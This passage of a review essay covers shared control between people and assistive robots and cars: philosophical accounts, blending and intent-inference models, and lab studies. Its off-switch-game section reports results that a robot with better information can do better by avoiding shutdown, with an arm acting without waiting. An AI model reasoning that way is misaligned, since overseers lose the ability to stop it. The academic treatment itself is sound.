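Otto's notebook has four features that make it a clear case. Suppose the robotic arm stores a map of where its user keeps everything in her kitchen. The map would match the notebook if:

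- she rarely acted without consulting it when it was relevant;
- she could get at the information without difficulty;
- she automatically accepted what it told her;
- she had consciously accepted the information earlier, and it was there for that reason.

A map that the arm made with its own camera would lack the fourth feature, past conscious acceptance of the information. Clark and Chalmers thought it arguable whether a belief requires this feature, since people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them.

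A designer who took this view seriously would make the map work without an internet connection and let the user correct it. Clark and Chalmers also suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, erasing the map in a software update would be closer to damaging the user's memory than to withdrawing a service.

The philosopher Brie Gertler regards the step from thinking processes to beliefs as the more contentious part of Clark and Chalmers's argument. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a close causal connection to a thinking process does not make something part of that process. Clark and Chalmers had anticipated this objection, arguing that the skull cannot count as the mind's boundary without a further reason why it matters.

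The four features pose a practical problem for designers however that dispute is settled. Three of them concern how readily a person uses information, and none requires the information to be correct. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto's who has written down 51st Street by mistake. He believes his notebook and walks to the wrong place. Similarly, the kitchen map could still be part of the user's mind after a visitor had moved all the cups. A designer who aimed only to provide these features could encourage people to rely on a device when it is wrong.

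### Plans and situated action

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that plans are resources for action but do not determine it in the way that many computer scientists assumed. A canoeist may plan a route between two rocks before entering rapids, but once there she responds to the current with skills that the plan doesn't describe. The plan is still useful because it puts her in a good position to use those skills.

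Suchman watched people use a photocopier whose help system compared their actions with a stored plan for the job. The machine could register a button press or an open lid, but not a puzzled conversation about what the last instruction meant, so it could treat a mistake as progress. O'Malley described a similar pattern in other computer use, where people sometimes act first and recognise the result as their goal only when they see it.

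Designers who accept Suchman's argument would show users what the machine has inferred they are doing and make misunderstandings easy to correct. The robotic arm might light up the cup it is heading for, so its user can redirect it before it closes its grip. Asking her to approve a complete plan for making tea would help less, since she may decide halfway through that she wants a biscuit. The software should treat that change as an ordinary part of the task rather than log it as an error.

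In 1993 the cognitive scientists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied that a program can also plan roughly, observe what happens and revise. This weakens the case against planning software but not the advice about repair. O'Malley also accepted that some behaviour follows plans. Following a plan may make people safer in emergencies. Buijsman and colleagues note, for example, that pilots memorise what to do when particular warning lights come on.

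### Skill and values in decision support

All these accounts concern how people use a device. Buijsman and colleagues ask how relying on a device that recommends decisions affects a person's autonomy. They understand autonomy as self-government, which requires competence and values that are the person's own, and they examine it within particular fields such as radiology or driving. They accept some losses of skill. For example, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may still produce better programs with an assistant than she ever did alone.

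Competence suffers immediately if people cannot tell when the system is failing. A radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding his breath during an MRI pauses the scan. But an AI system may give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence, so she gets no cue to stop relying on it and check. Competence can also fade over the years as people practise less.

To show how AI can affect values, Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant biased for or against it. The writers moved towards the assistant's opinion, both in their posts and when asked for their views afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing opinion, and 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues argue that many small shifts of this kind could leave people with values that are not authentically theirs, because people can judge whether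 a change fits who they are only if they can become aware of it.

This part of the argument is less well supported. The experiment found that most people did not notice the bias, but it did not show that they were unable to. It also measured their opinions about social media just after a writing task, not their settled values. Moreover, people absorb values from parents and colleagues without noticing, so if we object to the assistant's influence on these grounds, we might also have to object to much of an ordinary upbringing.

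The recommendations are that designers warn users when a case differs from the system's training data, and that organisations have staff practise without the system. Small deliberate obstacles, or "positive friction", could also prompt people to reflect on their values. NarxCare, for example, predicts whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted. Its records can include painkillers that a patient bought for a pet, so a note that a vet prescribed them would give the doctor a reason to doubt the score. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk losing their licences, so the note would do little to help a doctor who is afraid to act on it.

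Buijsman and colleagues admit that the evidence for warnings and friction is still limited. They also recommend giving people independent work instead of having them correct a machine. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans separately, and either could flag a possible cancer. The arrangement saved work and improved detection. Because the radiologist kept reading scans, Buijsman and colleagues infer that she would keep her skills.

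### Should a steering aid go unnoticed?

These pieces of advice conflict in the design of a steering aid. Suppose a motor gently turns the wheel towards the middle of the lane while the driver also steers. A designer following Winograd and Flores would want the driver to feel the road through the wheel and forget about the motor. The extended-mind conditions support this, since they include accepting the aid's guidance automatically. Buijsman and colleagues, however, want the driver to be able to stop accepting that guidance when it may be wrong.

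When a car's lane-keeping aid follows an old lane marking towards a barrier at roadworks, a driver who is steering feels the wheel pull the wrong way and can push back. The aid has become obstinate in Heidegger's sense. If the same car steers itself while she supervises with her hands in her lap, she doesn't feel the pull. Not having to handle the wheel makes the aid pleasant to use, but it also removes her warning, so the first thing she notices may be the barrier.

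Heidegger recognized that people ought to notice some equipment. *Being and Time* treats signs as tools for making something else conspicuous. One example is an arrow on a car that shows which way the driver will turn. Heidegger says the proper response to the arrow is to give way or stand still, rather than to study it. By the same reasoning, the motor's force could stay in the background while one sign shows whether the aid is on and a stronger one signals the driver to take the wheel.

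That removes the contradiction but leaves most of the design problem. The car can give the stronger sign only if it detects that something is wrong, and its software may assign high confidence to a camera reading that mistakes an old marking for a new one. A more sensitive warning would catch more of these errors but would also go off at every patch of worn paint. None of the philosophers explains how to set the threshold.

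Buijsman and colleagues favour steering aids that work through the wheel and pedals, which they report do not slow drivers' reactions. They cite a 1996 work by the moral philosopher Christine Korsgaard for this, evidently by mistake, so the claim needs support from elsewhere. The example also fits poorly with their preference for independent work, because the driver and the aid steer the same car at the same time. The driver's continued steering seems to be what matters, whether or not the machine has a separate task.

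### Symbiosis and parasitism

Licklider modelled human-machine partnership on the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. Biologists commonly use "symbiosis" more broadly, for close associations between species, including parasitism, in which one partner gains at the other's expense. Other wasps, for example, lay their eggs in figs without pollinating them. A close partnership between a person and a machine could therefore be called symbiotic whether it is good or bad for the person.

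Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, takes the comparison with biological symbiosis furthest by building a mathematical model of it. Chakraborty proposes a structural likeness, without claiming that AI is literally another species: partnerships last when both sides gain, neither can push all its burdens onto the other, and the surroundings allow for penalties and exit. People get memory, prediction and physical help from AI systems, which in turn need data, energy, maintenance and legal permission from people. Chakraborty calls the desired arrangement "conditional mutualism under governance", because a partnership that benefits both sides can become exploitative when conditions change.

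The model describes how a society of people and AI agents changes over time:

dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

Here x lists the state of every person and AI agent, including physical viability, trust, social legitimacy and, for AI agents, how far they have developed. b is outside support. A combines self-limitation, governance and penalties for conflict, and subtracts the benefits that people and AI agents give each other. The cubic term stops runaway growth. Chakraborty proves that if the restraining parts of A outweigh the mutual benefits, in a precise sense, the society settles into the same state wherever it starts.

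A system can settle into what the paper defines as a coexistence equilibrium without anyone doing well. If b is zero under that condition, the only resting state is x = 0, where no one has any viability, trust or legitimacy.

Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. An index of coexistence reached 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. Across 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state of little benefit. Chakraborty presents these as tests of the model's consistency, not measurements of real societies. The equations are based on the assumptions that mutual benefit helps both sides and that governance restrains conflict. AI development also raises the index directly, so governance that holds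 AI back lowers the score partly by definition.

The metaphor can mislead a designer here. A wasp has offspring at stake, but there is no obvious reason to value a robotic arm's development apart from what it does for people. The company that sells the arm does have something at stake, and parasitism is a useful comparison for its relationship with the user. If the company doubles the monthly fee once she depends on the arm and its map of her kitchen, it exploits her, even though she and the arm may work together as smoothly as ever. Chakraborty's emphasis on reversibility and exit suggests that an engineer could protect her by letting her take the map to another manufacturer's arm and by keeping the joystick working if she stops paying.

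## Mathematical models of shared control and deference

Engineers have built mathematical models of two decisions that designers cannot settle from philosophical accounts: how hard a steering aid should pull, and when a machine should let a person stop it. Each model starts from assumptions about the person and derives a rule that software can follow. Engineers can prove that the rule follows from the assumptions, but they need studies of people to find out whether the assumptions hold.

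### Blending two commands

Suppose that two cups stand on the wheelchair user's table, A on the left and B on the right. She pushes the joystick, and the software reads the push as a velocity for the robot's hand, u_h. It also calculates the velocity it would choose if it were working alone, u_r. The simplest arbitration rule is a weighted average of the two:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the arm follows only the joystick, and at 1 the joystick has no direct effect. If the user pushes straight ahead at 10 centimetres a second, and the software commands the same forward speed plus 4 centimetres a second to the left, then α = 0.5 moves the hand ahead at 10 centimetres a second and left at 2.

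The formula follows from the aim of staying close to both commands. A designer can penalise each departure by its square and choose the u that minimises

(1 − α)(u − u_h)² + α(u − u_r)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average. The derivation relies on the assumption that a command halfway between two good ones is also reasonably good.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, called this approach policy blending and showed that many older kinds of assistance are special cases of it. For example, if a robot takes over to finish a grasp once its hand is near the object, α jumps from 0 to 1. If a simulated force field pushes the hand away from obstacles, α is constant. They proposed that α should depend on the level of confidence in the software's prediction of what the person wants. They called assistance timid if α stays small even when confidence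 is high, and aggressive if α is large even when confidence is low.

The two commands can also cancel out. If the user pushes left at 10 centimetres a second, the software's command is 10 centimetres a second to the right and α is 0.5, the hand stops. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the user can always get it moving again with a different push, unless the software responds to every possible push with an opposite command that exactly cancels it. Their proof doesn't guarantee that the hand will go where the user wants.

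### Inferring which cup she wants

To set α by confidence, the software needs a probability for each cup. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies each cup's probability before the push by the probability that somebody who wanted that cup would push this way. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The second probability requires a model of the person. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people move fairly efficiently, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. For simple costs, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−extra path cost). The extra cost for cup A is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of continuing to A, minus the lowest cost of reaching A from the start.

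Suppose the software starts with even odds between goals A and B, and the user's first push has an extra cost of 0.2 if her goal is A and 1.2 if it is B. The likelihoods are exp(−0.2) = 0.82 and exp(−1.2) = 0.30, so the probability of A is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.30) = 0.73. A second identical push doubles both total extra costs and raises the probability to 0.88.

| Pushes so far | Extra cost if A | Extra cost if B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Gap |
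|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) measures confidence between two goals by the gap in the last column. If the designer sets α equal to this gap, the software's share of control rises from 0.46 to 0.76. With the commands described earlier, the hand drifts left at about 1.8 cm/s after the first push and 3 cm/s after the second.

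The extra cost is more informative than the distance to each cup because it depends on where the movement began. The hand may be nearest to A only because A stands close to the direct path to B. A rule that picks the nearest cup would then select A, even though the extra cost of going to B by this path would be close to zero.

The result also depends on two numbers the designer must supply, the starting odds and how efficiently the user moves. If she takes cup B three times out of four, the first push leaves the probability of A at only 0.48 and the second raises it to 0.71. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) represents efficiency with a "rationality" parameter, β, which multiplies the cost. Starting from even odds, the first push gives A a probability of 0.62 if β is 0.5 and 0.95 if β is 3. A user with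 a tremor needs a low β, because with a high one the arm could commit to a cup in response to a twitch.

Once the arm starts to help, software that infers the user's intention from where the hand has gone will count its own steering as evidence of what she wants. Suppose the arm responds to her first push by moving towards A, and this movement counts as much as a second push. The probability of A would reach 0.88 after only one push, and the arm would then help still more. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by calculating the probabilities from the user's inputs alone.

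### When the average is worse than either command

A vase 20 centimetres wide now stands between the hand and the cups. The user steers to pass 20 centimetres to the left of its centre, while the software has found a slightly shorter route 20 centimetres to the right. Both routes are safe, but the blended route passes the vase at −20 + 40α centimetres from its centre, counting left as negative. The hand knocks the vase over if α is between 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.46, it hits the vase almost in the middle. At 0.76, it clears the vase by less than half a centimetre, but on the right, although the user chose the left.

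*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) shows that adjusting α cannot properly solve this problem. If α is moderate, the result is unsafe; if it is large, the software overrides a safe choice; and if it is small, the person gets hardly any help. The paper proves that the average is the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the person when the models of the person and the robot each contain a single preferred route with a bell-shaped spread around it. When either model contains several plausible routes, this is generally no longer true.

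He proposed keeping all the safe routes and scoring each one by its merit and its closeness to the user's route. In a simplified version, the right-hand route might have a merit of 0.6 and the left-hand one 0.4. The software multiplies each merit by exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance from the user's route and s, here 20 centimetres, sets how closely the robot should follow her. The right-hand route is 40 centimetres from hers, so its score falls to 0.08, while the left-hand route matches hers and stays at 0.4. The arm therefore goes left, as she wanted, and can still help her keep clear of the vase.

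Trautman's other objection applies even when the table is empty. Many systems use the person's push to guess her goal, plan a movement towards that goal, and then average the plan with the same push, which can count the push twice as evidence. A designer might correct for this by lowering α, but Trautman found no principled way to decide by how much. He identified a fault in averaging but reported no experiments to show whether people would find his alternative easier to use.

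### Helping before the goal is known

Blending has another weakness if the software must predict the goal with fairly high confidence before it helps. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a feeding task in which such a system helped for only 31% of the time, because it took 29.4 seconds on average to predict with enough confidence which bite of food the person wanted. Yet all the bites were on the same plate, so moving the fork towards the plate would have helped with any of them.

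Javdani and colleagues treat the goal as a hidden fact in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. An exact solution would take into account everything the software might learn later, which is too much to compute for a moving arm. Their approximation, hindsight optimisation, chooses each action as if the goal would become known immediately afterwards. The software minimises

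Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

b(g) is the current probability of goal g, and x is the position of the hand. Q_g is the expected cost of finishing the task if g is the goal, the person has just given input u, and the robot now takes action a. The software adds these costs over all goals, weighting each by the probability of its goal.

Suppose the vase is gone and the cups stand 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, 15 centimetres to either side of its centre line. The cost is the remaining distance, and the software chooses the next 10 centimetres of movement.

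| Next movement | Distance left to A | Distance left to B | Expected distance at even odds | Expected distance when A has 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 cm | 42.7 cm | 42.7 cm | 42.7 cm |
| Straight ahead | 33.5 cm | 33.5 cm | 33.5 cm | 33.5 cm |
| Towards A | 32.7 cm | 35.8 cm | 34.3 cm | 33.1 cm |

At even odds, the best of these movements is straight ahead, which saves more than 9 of the 10 centimetres whichever cup she wants. After two pushes, heading for A is better. A blending rule with α equal to the gap would have given no help at even odds.

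The two rules agree when the hand is directly between the cups, because each centimetre towards A takes it a centimetre further from B. After one push, the expected saving is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 centimetres, equal to the gap. Confidence is therefore a sensible limit on help when the goals require opposite movements, but not when they require the same one.

Because the method averages costs instead of commands, it can also avoid the vase. Hitting it would have a high cost whichever cup the user wanted, so every term in the sum counts against that route. But the designer has to include the vase in the cost function. Javdani and colleagues used a simpler cost in their experiments, based only on distance to the target, and suggested adding collision avoidance later.

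Because the method assumes that the goal is about to become clear, it never acts to learn what the goal is. When the hand is between the cups and both are equally likely, the arm waits for another push. Javdani and colleagues consider this suitable for a joystick, because the person keeps supplying information and may dislike a robot that moves the hand around to test her. It suits software agents less well, because somebody who delegates a task may give no further input for an hour. The method also cannot weigh the benefit of asking a question against the interruption.

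### Entropy and learned assistance

With more than two goals, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities can mislead. If three cups have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the gap is 0.5 although the software has no idea which of two cups the user wants. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the goals:

H = −Σ p log p

Dividing by log n, where n is the number of goals, gives a scale from 0 for certainty to 1 for complete uncertainty. For the three cups, the result is 0.63.

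*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalised entropy as the operator's share of authority and gives the software the rest. Operators steer an arm that picks items from a container, and the software infers the intended item from the joystick and an eye tracker. In the two-cup example, the software would get 0.16 after one push and 0.47 after two, which is much more cautious than the 0.46 and 0.76 it would get if the gap were used with the same probabilities.

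The software then plans a short movement that minimises two penalties. The first is the squared distance from the operator's commanded position, multiplied by the entropy. The second is the sum of the squared distances from all possible targets, each weighted by the target's probability, with the sum multiplied by one minus the entropy. Explicit limits keep the hand away from obstacles such as the vase. In a trial with 20 people, this method was faster than two methods based on distance.

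It is still a form of averaging, because when no limit applies, the position that minimises these penalties is a weighted average of the commanded position and the targets' positions. With the three cups, the software pulls the hand, with a weight of 0.37, towards the empty space midway between the two likely cups. That may help from a distance, when the midpoint lies roughly in the right direction, but not once the hand is close.

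Farhadi and colleagues instead train a neural network to choose the amount of help from the full set of probabilities and the surroundings, such as how near the obstacles are. They explain why they use all the probabilities with an example of a small pill bottle and a large water glass. Suppose the bottle calls for an α of 0.8, the glass calls for 0.2, and the loss is the square of the error. If the two objects are equally likely, a system that guesses "bottle" has an error of either 0 or 0.6, for an average loss of 0.18. Choosing an α of 0.5 always gives an error of 0.3, for a loss of only 0.09.

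Farhadi and colleagues also present a theorem that the best amount of help falls as entropy rises, and rises as obstacles or other constraints become more severe. The result about constraints rests largely on the assumption that help becomes more valuable as they tighten. The result about entropy requires that help become more valuable as the goal becomes clearer. That is reasonable when the hand is between two cups, but it fails when both cups are straight ahead, because the same movement suits either. Designers should therefore not assume that less certainty always calls for less help.

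### Blending with pretrained robot models

Engineers can now also blend a person's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Such a model can attempt many tasks without a hand-written list of goals, but it often fails when objects are in unfamiliar positions. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, leave the model unchanged and combine its output with a person's joystick commands. They compare three rules for the model's share:

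- **Takeover:** α is 0 while the person is steering, which makes this traded control.
- **Equal blending:** α is 0.5 while the person is steering.
- **Agreement:** α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands.

Under all three rules, α is 1 when the person gives no command. Under the agreement rule, it is nearly 1 when the two commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and nearly 0 when they are opposed. A person can therefore back the arm out of a mistake by pushing directly against it, without overpowering it.

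The hand can still hit the vase. If the model steers diagonally left around it and the person pushes diagonally right, their commands are at right angles, so the agreement rule sets α to 0.5 and sends the hand straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both blending rules can cause such collisions. Takeover avoids these collisions because it never averages the two commands, but the person loses the model's help with precise movement when she intervenes. None of the rules estimates whether the model is right, so a model that is confidently wrong can keep full control until somebody notices.

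In *Assistron* (2026), a pretrained model makes the large movements on its own, and a person uses a joystick to help at points where contact with an object often causes failure. The person's command guides the model while it generates a movement, so the system doesn't need to average two finished commands. If the model could pass a vase on either side, pushing the joystick left can make it more likely to pass on the left.

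### When a machine should accept a stop

All these rules concern a person who is already steering. A machine that can act alone raises the question of whether it should give anyone the chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game with one person and one robot. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

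Suppose the arm is about to clear away a half-full cup. This is worth +4 to the user if she has finished her tea and −5 if she has not, and the software puts the probability that she has finished at 0.6. Switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4

If the arm waits and she never makes a mistake, she lets it take the cup when she has finished and stops it when she hasn't. The expected value is then 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The difference of 2 is the harm that her stops prevent.

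Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, because a rational person will stop it only in the 1% of cases where the action is bad. The proof depends on the robot treating a stop as evidence about the action. If it treated a stop as a random interruption, waiting would have no such advantage.

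People do make mistakes, however. Let e be the probability that the user makes the wrong choice, whichever choice is right. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

This exceeds 0.4 until e reaches about 0.45, so the arm should wait even for a user who is wrong four times in ten.

The two kinds of mistake affect the value of waiting differently. A user who approves every action changes no outcomes, so waiting for her is worth 0.4, the same as acting without her, and her approval adds only a record that it was given. If she stops every bad action but also stops some good ones by accident, waiting remains worthwhile until she stops five in six good actions. A designer can reduce accidental stops by moving or guarding the button, so e depends partly on the machine.

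The software's confidence changes the result more than the even-handed formula suggests. If the software puts the probability that she has finished at 0.95, acting is worth 3.55 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.05e, so it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 6% of the time. Suppose she is wrong 20% of the time and the true probability is still 0.6. Taking the cup is then worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 1.52, but the arm takes the cup because it calculates correctly from an estimate that is too high.

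Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the same trade-off for a robot whose uncertainty about an action's value follows a bell curve. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the expected value of the action and σ² is its variance, which measures the robot's uncertainty. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value to her rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were unrelated to the action's value.

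Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, because it can no longer identify which one to propose. The robot should be only as uncertain as the evidence justifies. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game with incomplete information and describes the same balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises that version as artificial and proposes a signalling game, a standard model in which one party's move can reveal information that the other lacks.

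*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even when a robot has the same goals as a perfectly rational person, it can do better by avoiding shutdown if the two have different information. Suppose the arm swings wide to avoid a cable that its user cannot see from her chair. The detour looks like a fault to her, so it is reasonable for her to press stop. The arm's software can predict this and calculate that acting without waiting for her will serve her better. The paper also finds that some obvious remedies can make the problem worse.

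Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is unimpaired. But the formula contains only an error rate, and a wheelchair user whose hand often slips could have the same rate as the toddler. Arguably, an adult should also be able to stop a machine in her own kitchen even when she is wrong. That right has no value in the model unless the designer adds it to the payoffs.

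### What the models assume about people

The software infers the user's goal from a list that somebody has to write. Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with one another, so it cannot show that all of them fit badly. Suppose a push has an extra cost of 5 for cup A and 6 for cup B. Neither cup explains the push well, perhaps because the user now wants a biscuit, but A still gets a probability of 0.73 because the difference is still 1. A designer could add a goal called "something else" with a fixed extra cost of 2 for every push. With equal starting odds, this goal would get a probability of 0.94 after the badly fitting push, while A would keep 0.65 after the original push.

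Javdani and colleagues also assume that the user's goal stays the same throughout the task, although she may choose any way of reaching it. Their model therefore never discounts old evidence. If the user makes five pushes towards A and then changes her mind, she needs five equally clear pushes towards B to return the odds to even. The arm works against her for most of that time, and this lasts longer if she expressed her first wish more clearly. A designer can give recent pushes more weight, but evidence of a steady intention will then fade sooner too.

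A third assumption in their method is that people act without taking the robot's help into account. Real users may push less once the arm starts to move, or exaggerate a push to make their meaning clear. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) lists this loop between the prediction and the user's behaviour as an open challenge. Javdani and colleagues cite a model in which users adapt to the robot and may even change their goals, but describe it as too demanding to compute for continuous movement. Training a network on simulated human actions, as Farhadi and colleagues do, does not remove the problem either.

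To adapt sensibly, the user would need to know what the software has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that standard methods help without showing her this, so she has to guess. It proposes choosing movements that both advance the task and reveal the robot's current estimate. An arm might veer noticeably towards A while the hand was still far away, so that she could correct it early. The detour would take a little extra time, and it would help only if she read the movement correctly.

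The off-switch calculation similarly assumes that the software has an accurate estimate of how often the user is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, which makes deference less risky than a fixed error rate would. Tired or bored supervisors may also err when the stakes are high, and a machine that asks for approval fifty times a day may increase their error rate.

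A rough estimate of the error rate e may be enough. The value of waiting falls linearly as e rises, so the software needs only the average of the possible rates. In the teacup example, waiting is also the safer mistake. The arm loses 0.2 if it waits for a user who chooses no better than a coin toss, but 2 if it takes the cup from a user who would have made no mistakes. An engineer who doesn't yet know the error rate therefore has good reason to start by letting the user decide.

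## Laboratory studies of shared control

Researchers usually test shared control by having volunteers do the same task with different kinds of help. They record how long the task takes and how much the volunteers move the joystick or steering wheel, then ask how much control they felt they had. Help usually improves speed and reduces effort. People often feel less in control as help increases, though a few recent designs seem to have avoided this.

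### Grasping and feeding with a robotic arm

Javdani and colleagues ran two trials of hindsight optimisation, which moves a robot arm towards all likely goals until one is clearly the most likely. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. Each person grasped every object once with hindsight optimisation and once with a conventional blending system, which helped only when the robot's hand was near an object.

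People were faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation than with blending. They noticed the speed, but they felt less in control and tended to prefer blending, although that preference could have been due to chance. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The joystick recordings may explain why opinions differed. Some who liked hindsight optimisation let the arm mostly move on its own and only corrected it, while those who preferred blending often used the joysticks to oppose the arm's movements.

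In the second, harder trial, twenty-two able-bodied adults used a joystick to steer a fork, held by a commercial assistive arm, until it was above one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six kinds of movement at a time, so people had to press a button to switch between them. Everyone tried four methods: no help, blending, hindsight optimisation, and full autonomy.

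The arm was fastest when it worked alone and next fastest with hindsight optimisation. Blending was not significantly faster than steering without help, because the software's confidence was high enough for it to assist only 31% of the time. It also assisted too late, since the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start. One person complained that "most of the hard work was done by me". With hindsight optimisation, eight people never had to press the switching button.

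Participants felt less in control with each increase in assistance, from no help to blending to hindsight optimisation to full autonomy. This time, however, they preferred hindsight optimisation to blending. They apparently accepted some loss of control in return for help with a difficult task, whereas grasping a glass had been easy enough without help.

The low ratings for full autonomy are harder to interpret because the arm chose the food as well as moving the fork. One person said "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". A fifth method, in which people named a bite and the arm fetched it, would have separated the effect of losing control over the fork from the effect of losing the choice of food.

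The methods also affected what people blamed for errors. Eight people missed a bite when the arm worked alone, and five of them criticised the algorithm. Nineteen missed at least once without help, but only two commented on their own performance. Others blamed things like the joystick or their view of the plate. When people shared control, they did not blame the algorithm even for its own alignment errors. A manufacturer that relied on complaints to find software faults might therefore miss some.

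### Steering wheels that push back

For cars, researchers have mostly studied haptic shared control, in which the driver feels a motor's pull through the steering wheel and can follow or resist it. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) limited the motor's torque to 5 newton-metres so that drivers could always overpower it.

Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, had 24 people drive a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a winding lane 2.2 metres wide, marked out with cones. Most earlier experiments had fixed the car's speed, but these drivers chose their own. They drove once without guidance and once with each of three kinds:

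| Guidance | Mean speed | Time off the road | Self-rated workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106 km/h | 7.2% | 48 |
| Continuous | 113 km/h | 3.4% | 33 |
| Continuous, fading out between 125 and 130 km/h | 106 km/h | 3.3% | 33 |
| Only when the car is about to drift from the lane centre | 108 km/h | 3.9% | 42 |

Continuous guidance halved the time drivers spent off the road and made driving feel easier, but drivers responded by speeding up, spending 24% of the time above 125 km/h compared with 10% when unaided. On a real road, the higher speed would leave them less time to react and make any crash worse. The other two designs kept most of the gain in accuracy without a significant rise in speed. A drawback of the fading design is that drivers who speed anyway get no help at 130 km/h.

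Continuous guidance can also leave after-effects when it stops. Melman and colleagues cite an earlier simulator experiment with 32 participants, in which guidance failed just before a curve and drivers made dangerous steering oscillations. Strong guidance produced the most accurate steering while it worked and the least accurate just after it failed. After the failure, drivers strayed on average as far as 68 centimetres from the lane centre, compared with 46 centimetres when they had steered unaided throughout. In a similar curve, they strayed as far as 27 centimetres with the guidance working and 44 centimetres unaided. Drivers soon adapted, and guidance that acted only when the car was drifting caused no detectable after-effect.

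The driver and the software can also steer against each other. A common cause is that the software aims for the exact centre of the lane, while people tend to cut curves a little. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, recorded how 16 people drove unaided and fitted a model to their average path. Their controller followed that path and began to turn the wheel for an approaching curve before the car had drifted. It reduced how often driver and motor pushed in opposite directions by a factor of 2.3, and drivers' torque by a factor of 3.2, compared with an older design that aimed for the centre.

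Yet the drivers rated the new guidance no more useful or satisfying than the old. The result may also overstate how well the design works, since Scholtens and colleagues fitted the path to the same 16 people who then tested it. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, however, reports that drivers accepted guidance more readily as its support for upcoming curves increased, up to a point.

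The driver's behaviour can also change the guidance. Normally, a lane-keeping aid resists a driver who wants to change lanes. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) describes an aid that detects this disagreement and switches to the lane the driver wants. In a simulator, the aid made lane changes smoother and improved lane keeping.

Drivers can also signal disagreement through their grip. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) estimated grip strength from electrical activity in the forearm muscles. Drivers needed less effort when the guidance weakened as their grip tightened. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) compared adaptive guidance, fixed guidance and unaided driving as 18 people made double lane changes. Adaptive guidance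 gave the lowest workload and the lowest risk of leaving the lane, whether or not the drivers were distracted.

Distracted drivers in the 2021 experiment also tended to loosen their grip and follow the fixed guidance. This is a problem for any design that treats a loose grip as consent, because a forearm sensor cannot distinguish a driver who is happy with the car's path from one who is not watching the road.

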